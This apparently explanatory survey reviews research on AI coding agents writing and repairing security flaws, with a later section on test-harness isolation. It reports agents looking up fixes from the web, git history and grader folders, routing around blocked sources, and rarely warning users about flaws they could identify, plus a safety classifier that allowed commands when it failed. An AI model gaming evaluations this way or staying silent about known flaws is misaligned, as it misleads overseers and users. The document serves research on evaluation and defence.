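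Across all 20 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 91% of its attempts with secure surroundings and 42% with insecure ones. The other agents had smaller gaps, all of at least 25 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues then changed the prompt. One version asked the agent to follow the repository's structure and code style. Another warned it not to bring in bugs from existing code, and a third reminded it to follow security best practices. They also asked three of the agents about vulnerable code they had written without any of these instructions. The resulting percentages measure different things:

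| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 25 to 49 points | The pass rate with secure surroundings minus the pass rate with insecure ones, for five agents with no extra instruction |
| 39 to 55 points | The same difference when the prompt asks for the repository's conventions |
| 11 to 32 points | The same difference when the prompt warns against copying bugs or gives the security reminder |
| 69.9% | The share of vulnerable implementations in which the agent identified the specific flaw when asked whether its code contained bugs, averaged over three agents |
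| 76.5% | The share of vulnerable implementations that the agent, asked for its reasons, explained by citing similar vulnerable code elsewhere |
| 0% to 11.8% | The share of vulnerable implementations whose final message warned the user about the flaw unprompted, for five agents |

The first three figures have percent signs in the paper, but they are differences in percentage points, so a gap of 55 doesn't mean that 55% of the code was vulnerable.

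The 69.9% figure is the most direct evidence of a gap between knowledge and code, because it concerns the same agent and the same flaw, and excludes generic warnings and unrelated bugs. However, the question encourages an agent to find fault, and Sun and colleagues asked it only about vulnerable code, so the false alarm rate is unknown. In about 30% of cases, the agent didn't find the flaw even when asked, so ignorance may explain some of the failures.

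The gaps for C and C++ don't estimate how often copying happens in ordinary work, because Sun and colleagues chose tasks that had similar code nearby, which gave the agent an obvious template. Their functionality check for these tasks was also weak, since a program only had to build. The web experiment had real functionality tests, and its average gap between secure and insecure neighbours was smaller, at 7.8 points. The stricter tests may not be the reason, because the neighbours in that experiment were also irrelevant to the task.

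### Why knowledge doesn't reach the code

#### Missing attention

A model may not consider security while writing code. The survey *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that code generation rewards programs that run and do what the user literally asked, but users usually don't state their security needs.

Two results fit this explanation. A general instruction to write secure code raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's CWEval score from 60.5% to 72.3%. *SecReason* (2026) describes a tool that scans code while the model is drafting it. On tasks where the model would otherwise introduce a flaw, the tool raised the share of secure, working results from below 15% to between 72.8% and 98.1%. However, the scanner also identifies the flaw, rather than only redirecting the model's attention.

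Library design can have a similar effect. A program that checks a signed login token should specify which signature algorithm it accepts. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that 73% of otherwise working Go programs got this wrong, compared with 4% of Python programs. The Python library requires the programmer to name an algorithm before it will decode a token, so the model can't overlook the decision. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) gives an example involving path traversal. When asked for code to serve an image by name, Google's Gemini wrote code that opened whatever path the user supplied, while IBM's watsonx used a library function that blocks access outside the folder.

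But attention can't be the whole explanation. When Patir and colleagues named the relevant security principles in the prompt, the share of working programs that were secure rose by 12.4 percentage points. The share of all programs that were both working and secure fell by 1.1 points, because fewer programs worked. Sun and colleagues warned agents about existing bugs, but the agents still did worse when the surrounding code was insecure.

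#### Conflicting instructions

An agent may also treat consistency with the repository as part of its job. The wider gaps under the prompt about conventions and the agents' own explanations both support this, although a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its choice.

The gaps were already 25 to 49 points without the extra instruction, so they can occur without an explicit conflict. Agents could also have written secure code within the rules of the task. In OpenSC, for example, the length check fits inside the region the agent was asked to write. Agents seem to treat the existing code as an example, whether or not anyone tells them to follow it.

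Insecure neighbours had little effect when their type of weakness couldn't occur in the new application, which suggests that agents copy particular patterns rather than becoming careless in general. Warnings also reduced the benefit of secure neighbours, so the agents seem to have relied less on all existing code, not just the insecure parts.

#### Weak software construction

Some models often fail to produce a working application, so its security never becomes relevant. On BaxBench, 87% of Qwen2.5-14B's applications didn't work, while only 9% worked but were insecure. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, the figures were 47% and 18%. Most of the BaxBench gap therefore comes from failures to build working software. Part of it may come from the test setup, since all the systems in the main comparison scored zero on Rust.

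Software construction explains much less on CWEval. Running GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini in the Codex harness, with access to a shell and files, raised its score from 60.5% to 91.6%, less than a point below its knowledge score. Patir and colleagues attribute this gain to better software construction. But only 14 more of the 119 programs worked, while 37 more were both working and secure, so the harness must also have made working programs more secure. This may be because the agent could test its code or because of Codex's standing instructions. KAUGE doesn't separate these possibilities.

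GPT-5.6 Sol passed 91% of its attempts at the same C and C++ tasks when the surrounding code was secure, so an inability to write safe code also can't explain why it copied insecure code. Its failures in Codex show that a harness doesn't reliably close the gap between what an agent knows and what it writes. CWEval's tasks ask for isolated functions, so agents have no insecure surrounding code to copy.

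### New code and old code

An agent that is good at repairing vulnerabilities may still write insecure new code. A repair task tells the agent that security matters and often describes the flaw, while a request for a new feature usually doesn't mention security, so the agent has to consider it unprompted. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex passed nearly all of SEC-bench's repair tasks, but only 42% of its attempts passed when it wrote new C and C++ code where the surrounding code was insecure.

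The percentages from KAUGE and the copying experiments shouldn't be applied to repair, but the same mechanisms may affect it. A patch is new code, and the repository around it contains at least one vulnerability. If an agent rewrites the file server's download handler using the preview handler as a model, it could copy the same path traversal flaw. The instruction to repair a vulnerability might help the agent avoid this, much as a security reminder does, but the reminder narrowed the gap without closing it.

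The other failures have close parallels in repair. Validating the wrong property of a header resembles the maintainers' incomplete first fix for plexus-utils. Repairs can also break the program, as the defensive PHP patch did. When Patir and colleagues had GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini criticise and revise its own code, 95.8% of its working CWEval programs were secure, but the share of its programs that worked fell from 84.9% to 59.7%. In one task, it switched to a more modern encryption mode and broke the decryption the task required.

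This complicates Sun and colleagues' suggestion that agents review their work before submitting it. The 69.9% figure makes such a review promising, but they didn't measure whether agents then repair the flaws without breaking anything. The self-criticism result comes from an older model that couldn't run its code, so a current agent that can run tests might do better. P2Patch's gains from repeated attacks offer some support for this.

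## Trials that give agents security guidance

Agents often write security flaws that they can explain when asked, so an obvious remedy is to give them the relevant knowledge while they work. Researchers have tried giving agents general principles, such as a published list of secure-coding rules, or a diagnosis of the particular flaw. They have also tried executable feedback, the results of running tests or other tools on the agent's code.

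### Whether a lesson lasts

*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents learn from their own security failures. It used 14 sequences of Python tasks from SeCodePLT, a benchmark in which each task targets one type of weakness and has both functionality and security tests. Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code all ran the same small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

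Each sequence began with a task on which all three agents had written working but vulnerable code. The researchers showed the agent the failing security tests, without naming the vulnerability, and asked it to fix the code. It succeeded in 36 of 42 cases (85.7%). After up to six unrelated tasks, the agent received two more tasks with the same type of weakness: a variant of the original problem and a different problem.

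The fix had almost no effect on how often the agents produced the same type of flaw in a new session. They wrote working code with that type of flaw in 26.7% of attempts, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure.

The agents did somewhat better when the conversation containing the fix continued. When a variant of the original problem came straight after the fix, the rate of working but vulnerable code fell from 36.7% to 13.9%. The rate didn't fall on different problems, so the agents seem to have learned how to fix one problem rather than a rule about the weakness behind it.

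Coding agents can keep notes between sessions in an instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md`, that they read at startup. None of the agents recorded the fix in theirs unprompted. When asked for a note, they wrote one in 28 of 36 cases. The notes helped on variants about as much as continuing the conversation did, but on different problems the improvement was only 2 to 4 points and could be due to chance. Nearly half of the notes tied the lesson to functions or fields from the task the agent had just fixed.

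### How specific the guidance has to be

Guo and colleagues then gave agents written guidance for the same later tasks, in new sessions that didn't include an earlier fix. The guidance ranged from a one-line reminder to a description of the benchmark's own fix.

| Guidance in the prompt | Attempts with working but vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| A one-line security reminder | 25.3% |
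| All 218 OWASP principles | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant OWASP principles, chosen by hand | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, restated for the class of code | 16.7% |
| Instructions on what this task's code must check | 6.9% |
| A description of the reference fix | 8.1% |

The reminder and the published principles may have had no effect, since the differences could be due to chance, even though one of the principles directly addressed the vulnerability in 19 of the 27 later tasks. Restating the relevant principle for the class of code cut the rate by 10.8 points, with little loss of working code.

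For the file server, a general principle might be to validate all input. A principle for the class of code might be that whenever a request supplies a file name, the program should resolve the path and refuse any file outside the permitted folder. Task-specific instructions would add that the preview handler needs this check. Those instructions are very effective, but the writer must already know where the flaw is. A principle for a class of code has to be written only once. *Not Just Any Example* (2026) explores a similar idea for repair, grouping real security patches by strategy because patches that look different often make the same kind of change.

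An older result is more favorable to reminders. *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt* (Kozak et al., 2025) examined insecure actions by agents setting up software. Reminders brought GPT-4.1 to full or nearly full remediation, while other models lagged behind. This doesn't contradict the table, because the study looked at what agents did on the machine rather than the code they wrote, but it suggests that the effect of a reminder depends a lot on the model.

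### Principles that change after each failure

PRECEPT, the system Guo and colleagues' paper is named after, automates the restating. It keeps a library of secure-coding principles that the agent reads on every task, and revises them when the agent's code fails. The library starts with published text from OWASP and similar sources. A revised principle specifies the situation in which it applies, the check the code must make, and the behaviour the code must still allow.

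Each round has four steps:

1. The agent attempts 507 training tasks with the current library.
2. Separate copies of the model work out why each failure occurred. A principle may be missing, the agent may not have opened it, it may ask for the wrong check, or it may be so strict that the code rejects valid input.
3. The copies draft a revision for a whole class of code, without names or details from any training task.
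4. The agent runs again with the old and new libraries. PRECEPT keeps the revision only if the results improve and the share of working code stays within about three points of the agent's share without any library.

One principle in the library covers redirects, where a website sends the visitor to another address. The published version was so general that the agent's code redirected to any target. A later version included a check, but it allowed `//evil.com`, which a browser treats as an address on a different site. PRECEPT classed this as a wrong check and revised it.

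Guo and colleagues tested the finished libraries on 129 tasks from groups of problems that the training had not included. They report the share of attempts that produce working code (*P*), the share of that working code that is secure (*S*), and the share of attempts that produce code that is both (*J*):

$$J = P \times S$$

| Agent and guidance | Working (*P*) | Secure share of working code (*S*) | Working and secure (*J*) |
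|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, no guidance | 51.3% | 81.3% | 41.7% |
| Codex, published principles | 50.7% | 83.8% | 42.5% |
| Codex, PRECEPT | 51.4% | 98.5% | 50.6% |
| Claude Code, no guidance | 46.3% | 79.7% | 36.9% |
| Claude Code, published principles | 48.9% | 84.8% | 41.5% |
| Claude Code, PRECEPT | 49.8% | 97.1% | 48.5% |
| Qwen Code, no guidance | 45.0% | 81.9% | 36.9% |
| Qwen Code, published principles | 47.6% | 85.5% | 40.7% |
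| Qwen Code, PRECEPT | 48.9% | 97.8% | 47.8% |

PRECEPT brought *S* close to 100%, but about half of all attempts still produced code that didn't work. *J*, the more useful measure of progress, rose by 8.9 to 11.6 points. Guo and colleagues also set three other methods that learn from experience to maximise the same score, but their results were close to those of agents given no guidance or the published principles.

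The researchers also repeated the recurrence test, giving agents a finished PRECEPT library for the later tasks. The share of attempts with working but vulnerable code fell to 11.5%, compared with 15.0% for agents using their own notes. PRECEPT had an advantage in this comparison because its library drew on hundreds of training tasks covering the same types of weakness, while each note drew on one fix.

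The gains seem to depend on whether the training covered the weaknesses and languages being tested. The researchers trained another library on 73 tasks from CWEval, the benchmark of small functions that KAUGE also used, and tested it on types of weakness absent from the training. That library did about as well as the published principles it started from. With the SeCodePLT library, more of the agent's working Python code on CWEval was secure, but the agent produced less working code in C, C++ and JavaScript, which were not in the library's training.

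An agent can also apply a learned principle where it doesn't fit. One principle was to fill in text templates with Python's `str.format`, to avoid exposing sensitive information. Some other tasks used HTML templates with placeholders written `{{name}}`, and `str.format` treats a double brace as a literal brace. Codex therefore turned `Hello, {{name}}!` into `Hello, {Alice}!`. On the tasks for that type of weakness, 72% of the attempts in which Codex had opened this principle failed their functionality tests, compared with 33% of the attempts in which it hadn't.

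### Guidance inside real projects

SeCodePLT's tasks are short, and an agent typically needs nine tool calls to finish one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 200 feature requests for real Python projects that average 162,000 lines of code. To make each task, they found a commit that fixed a vulnerability, went back to the version before it and deleted the feature that contained the flaw. The agent has to write the feature again from a description that doesn't mention the flaw. The researchers grade the result with the project's functionality tests and the tests from the security fix.

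SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, the best combination of agent and model in 2025, wrote working code for 61% of the tasks, but only 10.5% of its solutions were both working and secure, or about 17% of the working ones. Guo and colleagues quote slightly different figures for the same combination, 57% and 11.8%. They also cite SecureVibeBench, a benchmark of C and C++ tasks on which the best agent wrote working, secure code 23.8% of the time.

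Zhao and colleagues gave agents general security advice, asked them to identify the likely type of weakness themselves, or told them the correct type. These hints made the code more secure but lowered the share of working solutions by about 7 percentage points, and fewer solutions were both working and secure. They suggest that the agents concentrated on security checks and neglected the feature. KAUGE produced the same trade-off when its prompts named the relevant principles.

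In 2026, Guo and colleagues ran PRECEPT on 184 of the SusVibes tasks, using Codex with Qwen3.6. On the 48 tasks they kept for testing, Codex wrote working, secure code in 6.9% of attempts without guidance. The rate was also 6.9% with a library trained on SeCodePLT and with one trained on other SusVibes projects. The test was small and could have missed a modest gain, but it would probably have detected an improvement as large as the one on SeCodePLT.

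Part of the difficulty is that a project may enforce security in its own way. For example, the Jinja template engine had a flaw (CVE-2024-22195) in how it built HTML attributes. Codex correctly escaped the attributes' values, as the general principle on output encoding requires. But an attacker could put a space in an attribute's name to add a second attribute that could run code. Following the general principle would not have led Codex to check the name.

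Codex also spent little of the longer task reading the guidance. During training, it made a median of 108 tool calls on a SusVibes task, and the library supplied 0.11% of the text it read, compared with 5.6% on SeCodePLT. Of 30 test tasks where its code worked but remained vulnerable, Codex opened no library documents on 10. On most of the others, it read the documents before its first edit and never returned to them.

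### Correct and incorrect diagnoses

A repair agent usually starts with some account of the flaw, such as a bug report. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) varied this account on its author's 20-task Python benchmark, CVE-Bench. Five models received either the full security advisory, a report of what an attacker could do that left out the flaw's location, or the file and function name with only a hint of the problem. Hidden security tests and the project's own tests graded the patches.

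Across the five models, agents repaired 49 of 100 cases when given the advisory, 39 when given only the symptoms and 36 when given only the location. GPT-5.5 repaired 12, 8 and 10 of 20 in the same three conditions. The differences for individual models could be due to chance, but a fuller diagnosis probably helps. The agents had only 20 turns and no shell, which may have lowered all the scores.

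These diagnoses were all correct, but in practice a bug report may misidentify the cause or suggest the wrong fix. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested the effects of such errors in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (2026). They work at 1Password, which sells password managers and other security products. FLAWED stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects".

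The researchers chose six serious vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, Chrome, Spring AI, ActiveMQ, Exim and Gemini CLI. They picked flaws disclosed between March and May 2026 so that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. They also picked flaws whose official fixes changed several files, functions or code paths.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 worked on each flaw in three modes: writing a patch in one go, revising it with the help of a validator, and exploring freely. Each mode used nine prompts, which differed in style, detail and accuracy. With 20 attempts for every combination of model, flaw, mode and prompt, this produced 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 in which the model appeared to have looked for the official fix, leaving 6,080. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* gives the full breakdown:

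| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixes the vulnerability and nothing else goes wrong (a clean fix) | 26.0% |
| Fixes the vulnerability but wrongly changes the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Doesn't fix the vulnerability | 49.3% |
| Fixes the vulnerability but adds a new one | 2.3% |
| Doesn't fix the vulnerability and adds a new one | 2.2% |

Many of the apparent successes were also fragile. In Spring AI, an attacker could run code by getting text into a component that evaluates expressions. Both models often escaped certain characters in the text, which blocked the known attack but left the unsafe evaluator in place. A sound repair would replace the evaluator with a restricted one. 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs* counts only 17% of the patches as robust fixes.

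#### Two measures of success

News reports quote a success rate of 65% with correct guidance, which is higher than the 26% above because it uses a looser measure. This measure apparently counts a patch that fixes the vulnerability even if it changes other behaviour. *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (Underhill, 2026) reports it for three levels of guidance. The clean-fix rates are from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) and a Japanese news report from HeadTopics, *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*.

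| Guidance | Fix success (looser measure) | Clean fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.0% | 31% |
| None on how to fix the flaw | 50.4% | 24.7% |
| Wrong | 15.2% | 7.4% or 15% |

HeadTopics reports a clean-fix rate of 7.4% for prompts with a plausible but wrong fix, while 1Password reports 15% for prompts with wrong information about either the cause or the fix. The rates may differ because the sources group the prompts differently, or because 1Password used the figure from the looser measure.

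On both measures, wrong guidance hurt more than correct guidance helped. Compared with no guidance, correct guidance raised fix success by about 15 points and wrong guidance lowered it by about 35. The models often followed a wrong instruction even after their own tool calls produced evidence against it. Someone unsure of the cause may therefore do better to describe only the symptoms.

More detailed prompts raised fix success from 51.8% to 76.3%, according to Underhill, but hardly changed how often a patch introduced a new vulnerability.

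#### How far to trust the FLAWED figures

The 6,080 patches are repeated attempts at only six problems, and results varied widely among the six. More attempts at the same flaws wouldn't show how well the models handle others. The researchers chose complex flaws, so the 26% rate is probably lower than the rate for ordinary ones. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that the study left out newer models such as Anthropic's Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol.

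The grading is a bigger problem, because the models under test did it. Each patch received one grade from the model that wrote it, in a fresh session, and another from the other model, and the reported results average the two. The criteria themselves were strict, since a clean fix had to close every known exploit path without wrongly changing the program's behaviour.

flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile review, cites several of the paper's own findings against it. The automated grades matched the researchers' judgement only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw, the graders used the maintainers' first fix as the correct answer, although that fix contained a bug that the maintainers corrected in the next commit. Of 783 patches for this flaw, 248 had the same bug, and the graders caught 24.

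These particular errors make the patches look better than they were. The study reports new vulnerabilities in 4.5% of all patches, but adding the 224 missed patches would raise the rate to about 8% if none of them is already counted. Some of the Chrome fixes counted as clean had also only moved the vulnerability elsewhere in the code. The review is persuasive that the 26% is unreliable, but these examples suggest that it is too high, at least for two of the six flaws.

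Grading errors like these matter less when comparing correct with wrong guidance, because the gap there is about 50 points on the looser measure. They could change the size of the gap but are unlikely to account for all of it.

The study also has no human baseline. The maintainers' faulty first fix for Linux shows that experts make mistakes on these flaws too, but one example doesn't establish how often they do.

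Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that the paper contains arithmetic errors and claims there is very little prior work without citing AutoPatchBench. The paper's "peer review" consisted of comments from three people in the industry. 1Password also has a commercial interest in the subject and advertises its products on its page about the research. However, the company has released every patch and the grading software, so others can regrade the results. It also acknowledges that its cost limits and default tool settings may have held the agents back.

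### Feedback from running the code

When 1Password asked the AI companies for comment, Anthropic recommended verifying patches by running them rather than inspecting them. Anthropic made one of the models in the study, so it isn't neutral, but Guo and colleagues' experiment supports the advice. Their agents repaired most of the flaws after seeing the failing security tests. The researchers had chosen tasks that the agents often failed, so a lucky second attempt is unlikely to explain most of the repairs.

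However, the same tests also graded the repairs, so some patches may block only the tested attacks. In FLAWED, agents often closed the path that a proof of concept used but left open a parallel path to the same flaw.

Some feedback helps with more basic errors, such as badly formatted patches. In *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), eight models wrote patches in a single reply, without editing the files directly. On average, only 62.5% of the patches could be applied to the repository. Others had wrong line numbers or explanatory text mixed in with the code. When the models received the error messages from `git apply`, the command that applies a patch, they could fix the format in most cases. This lets more patches reach the security tests, but the messages don't show whether a patch fixes the vulnerability.

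Tests that omit the attack can mislead an agent. In one CVE-Bench task, JupyterHub, a server for shared programming notebooks, exempted too many requests from its protection against forgery. GPT-5.4-mini found the right file but removed the wrong exemption. Every existing test passed, although the requests an attacker would use were still exempt.

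## Experiments on what the agent can see and reach during a test

Agents also pick up information from the test environment, even when nobody intended it as guidance. Two evaluators can give the same model the same vulnerability and report different scores because one of them supplied a build script or left the network open. Such information can help the agent do the work or give away the answer. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing ran two controlled experiments on information that helps the agent do the work, using the same 112 bugs on which they compared three Claude models.

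### Build instructions

OpenCode with Claude Sonnet 4.0 ran on every bug under two conditions. In one, the prompt included the scripts the grader uses to build the project and run its regression tests. In the other, the agent had to work out from the repository how to do both.

| Language | Bugs | Stops the PoC, without → with instructions | Passes the developer's test, without → with instructions |
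|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++ | 25 | 72.0% → 92.0% | 28.0% → 36.0% |
| Go | 62 | 72.6% → 69.4% | 40.3% → 41.9% |
| Rust | 25 | 80.0% → 84.0% | 56.0% → 56.0% |
| All | 112 | 74.1% → 77.7% | 41.1% → 43.8% |

An agent has to build a program to test its patch. Go and Rust projects usually build with one standard command, so the agent rarely needs to be told how. C and C++ projects use CMake, Autotools, hand-written Makefiles or their own scripts, which probably explains why only the C and C++ group gained much.

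The 20-point gain is a difference of five bugs, from 18 to 23. On the developer's tests, the gain was two bugs. The effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain because these differences are small and each condition ran only once. Even if five bugs changed for the better and none for the worse, a result that lopsided would happen by chance about one time in sixteen.

### A readable proof of concept

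The other experiment tested whether showing the agent the PoC helps. For Go, the PoC was a short program that calls the vulnerable function, and the researchers put its code in the prompt. For C and C++, they gave the agent the path to the PoC file. The prompt always included build instructions.

In Go, the share of patches that stopped the PoC rose from 69.4% (43 bugs) to 95.2% (59 bugs). Only three patches still failed to stop it, so at most three bugs can have got worse, and the rise is unlikely to be luck. The share that passed the developer's test rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%, a gain of four bugs that could be luck. Most of the additional patches therefore stopped the PoC without doing what the maintainers intended.

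In C and C++, neither rate changed. Le, Shi and Xing conclude that the form of a PoC matters more than whether the agent has one, because a readable program shows which function is at fault and how callers use it, while a binary file shows very little. Their experiment can't fully separate the effect of the PoC's form from other differences. The C and C++ agents already had a sanitizer report that pointed to the crash, and they stopped 92% of the PoCs without seeing them. Also, the paper's inventory lists only 10 of the 25 C and C++ PoCs as binary files, with 10 as text files and 5 as source programs like the Go ones.

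The Go result shows that benchmarks that supply the PoC, such as SEC-bench and PatchBench, aren't directly comparable with those that withhold it. But the result may overstate how much a typical bug report would help, because the researchers wrote 37 of the 62 Go programs themselves.

### Answers left within reach

Le, Shi and Xing also describe runs in which Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, found the answer in its environment:

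- With web search on, as it is by default, the agent made four web requests about a bug in the Go compression package xz. The last one fetched the fix itself. The agent's patch passed both the PoC and the developer's test, and its final message cited the page.
- For a bug in bluemonday, which removes dangerous code from web pages, the researchers left the project's full git history in place. The bug report mentioned an earlier, related issue. The agent found the fix for that issue and followed it almost line for line.
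- In an early version of the harness, the agent ran as root, the account with access to everything, and could read a folder that also held the grader's files. A settings file there gave the location of the maintainers' patch for a PHP bug. The agent's edits were identical to that patch.

This differs from memorisation because the model doesn't need to have memorised the fix. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls it solution contamination, which means solving a task with information that wouldn't be available in the situation the test imitates.

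Case studies don't show how much contamination adds to a score. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured this for general bugs in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software issues. Jain works at Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer. An AI auditor read 731 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, mostly from the web. When Cursor removed the git history and restricted the network, the scores changed as follows:

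| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, so leaks can distort comparisons between models as well as raise scores overall.

If Opus 4.8 retrieved 63% of its successful fixes, as the audit suggests, retrieval contributed to about 55 points of its 87.1% score. But its score fell only 14 points when retrieval became much harder, so it could apparently have repaired most of those bugs without looking up the fix. Some of the 14-point drop may also be lost legitimate work, since the strict harness blocks ordinary web use too.

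These are a company's own figures, although its model came out worst. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a change in the same direction. Once leaks were blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Neither study measured security repairs.

### Closing the routes

In their standard harness, Le, Shi and Xing close these routes with four measures.

Separate mounts, which are folders that a container makes available to the programs inside it, keep the grader's files away from the agent. The agent gets the source code, the bug report and whatever scripts or proof of concept the experiment allows. Only the grader can read the maintainers' patch and tests. The agent also runs as an ordinary user, not as root, so it can't override these permissions.

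The harness checks out the vulnerable version, deletes the project's git history and starts a new one with a single commit. Checking out an older version isn't enough, because git keeps the data from later commits even after someone deletes the branch that led to them (Gui, 2026, *Coding or Cheating?*).

Finally, the container connects only to an internal network, where a proxy passes the agent's requests to the model. Switching off the web search tool alone would not block web access, because an agent with a shell can also download pages from the command line.

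When one source of a fix is removed or blocked, agents often look for another. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an audit of 66 sessions with cleaned repository histories, in 24 of which the agent downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026), from the AI company Poolside, reports that after the researchers cleaned the history and blocked GitHub, agents searched web archives and package registries (sites that distribute software libraries), though not all of these attempts succeeded.

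Agents often need package registries to install a project's dependencies, and Cursor's strict harness still allows access to approved ones. But CAISI found OpenAI's o3 model installing the newest version of a library to read the corrected code, so the strict harness may leak some answers.

The harness can also leak answers through its messages. *Avalon-M1* describes a training environment that listed the hidden tests, with the result of each, after every failed submission. Another environment read the agent's score from a file that the agent could write to. The harness therefore has to stop the agent from changing the grader's files as well as from reading them.

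### How much to take away

These measures also remove things a developer would have. The fix the agent found in bluemonday's history was older than the bug, so a maintainer could have looked it up too. Le, Shi and Xing call the agent's search perfectly reasonable but still treat the result as a leak, because the old fix contained the answer. It arguably isn't a leak under CAISI's definition.

A less drastic remedy is to keep the history up to the vulnerable version and delete only what came later. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes this approach for SWE-bench Pro. Keeping the earlier history matches real maintenance more closely, but a single-commit repository is simpler to check and gives the agent fewer hints. Some repair methods depend on the history. *AgenticRepair* (2026) uses past commits as one of its three kinds of context, so a single-commit repository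 would disable part of it.

Closing the network also has drawbacks. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans web access but acknowledges that some bug reports link to pages or images that the agent then can't open. Adams and colleagues note that looking things up online is part of an agent's normal work. CAISI runs its coding evaluations fully offline, but its cybersecurity evaluations allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites. Repairing a vulnerability resembles both kinds of task, but for a published vulnerability the offline rule seems safer, provided that the evaluator installs the dependencies beforehand.

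### A safety check that stalled

Le, Shi and Xing noticed that some runs took tens of minutes longer than they should have. Commands that finished in under a second by hand seemed to take about two minutes when the agent issued them. The transcripts gave no reason, but the proxy's log of requests did:

1. The main model proposed a shell command.
2. Claude Code sent the command to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to classify whether it was safe.
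3. The researchers had set up their proxy to pass on requests only for the main model, so this request got no answer.
4. After about 120 seconds, Claude Code gave up waiting and allowed the command.
5. The command ran, usually in a few milliseconds.

The harness normally gave each run 1,800 seconds, so fifteen stalled commands would use it all up. The delay hurt most on large projects, where an agent needs many commands to explore the code and run tests. The resulting timeouts would have counted as failures of the model in a benchmark. The researchers don't report how many repairs the delay prevented.

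The check also protected nothing in these runs, since it allowed every command without a verdict, so any protection came from the container. The researchers' own setup was partly at fault, and the check may still be useful when it can reach its model. But the failure shows the danger of a safeguard that allows actions when it breaks down. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing access by default, the check would have blocked every command. That would have ruined the runs too, but the researchers would have noticed at once.

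They fixed the delay by changing a setting to send the safety requests to a model the proxy could reach. They advise monitoring all requests to models, not just the agent's transcript, and discarding affected runs instead of scoring them as failures.

### Harnesses without a shell

Another way to stop agents from looking up answers is to give them no shell. In *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, giovannigatti describes doing this for CVE-Bench, the benchmark of 20 Python vulnerabilities. The agent can list, read, search and edit files in the repository and run tests with pytest, Python's usual testing tool. It can't run other commands, and giovannigatti acknowledges this may handicap some models.

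Poolside's two Laguna models tried to call a shell in 22 of their 120 runs. No shell was available, so every call failed, and some runs used several of their 20 turns this way. The three OpenAI models never tried to call one. They repaired 85 of 180 cases (47%), compared with 39 of 120 (33%) for the Laguna models. The missing shell may explain part of that gap, but nobody has run the benchmark with one.

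A shell lets an agent observe the program it is repairing, for example by attacking a running file server before and after patching it. Without a shell, the agent would have to write the attack as a test or infer the result from the code. In a C project, it might not even be able to check that its patch compiles.

Two experiments suggest that the loss from not running code can be small. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 general Python bugs, keeping each agent's harness the same and varying only its access to code execution. Agents without that access could still search and read files, but the project's dependencies weren't installed and the prompt told them not to run tests. Claude Code repaired 63% of the bugs without running code and 64% with unlimited runs. Averaged over Claude Code and Codex, the difference was 1.25 percentage points, which could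 be due to chance.

Between 81% and 100% of the failed patches from Claude Code and Codex had passed the checks that the agents chose to run, so those checks were a poor way to judge a patch. The agents also found the right file more than 95% of the time without running anything, so running code could not have helped much with finding the file.

*RoboDx* (2026) tested Claude Opus in two harnesses, one with a fixed set of tools and no shell, and the other with only a shell. Each task involved robot software with two planted faults. The agent fully repaired 8 of 20 tasks with the shell and 6 without it. According to the paper, one attempt at each of 20 tasks is not enough to determine whether the two harnesses differ.

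Neither experiment involved security flaws. Running code may matter more for memory bugs in C and C++, where agents did better when they were told how to compile and test the code. A low score from a harness without a shell is therefore weak evidence that a model can't repair a vulnerability with normal tools.

### Valid scores and safe runs

Isolation can make a score valid by keeping the answers away from the agent, and it can prevent harm by keeping the agent away from things it could damage. Closing the network does both, but other measures do only one. For example, deleting the git history makes a score more trustworthy but doesn't prevent harm.

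A test can give agents open network access and still produce a valid score. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can judge if a vulnerability in a software component is exploitable. Its agents can search the web because security experts wrote the answers and didn't publish them. Withholding the answers protects the score reasonably well, but it doesn't stop an agent from reaching other people's computers.

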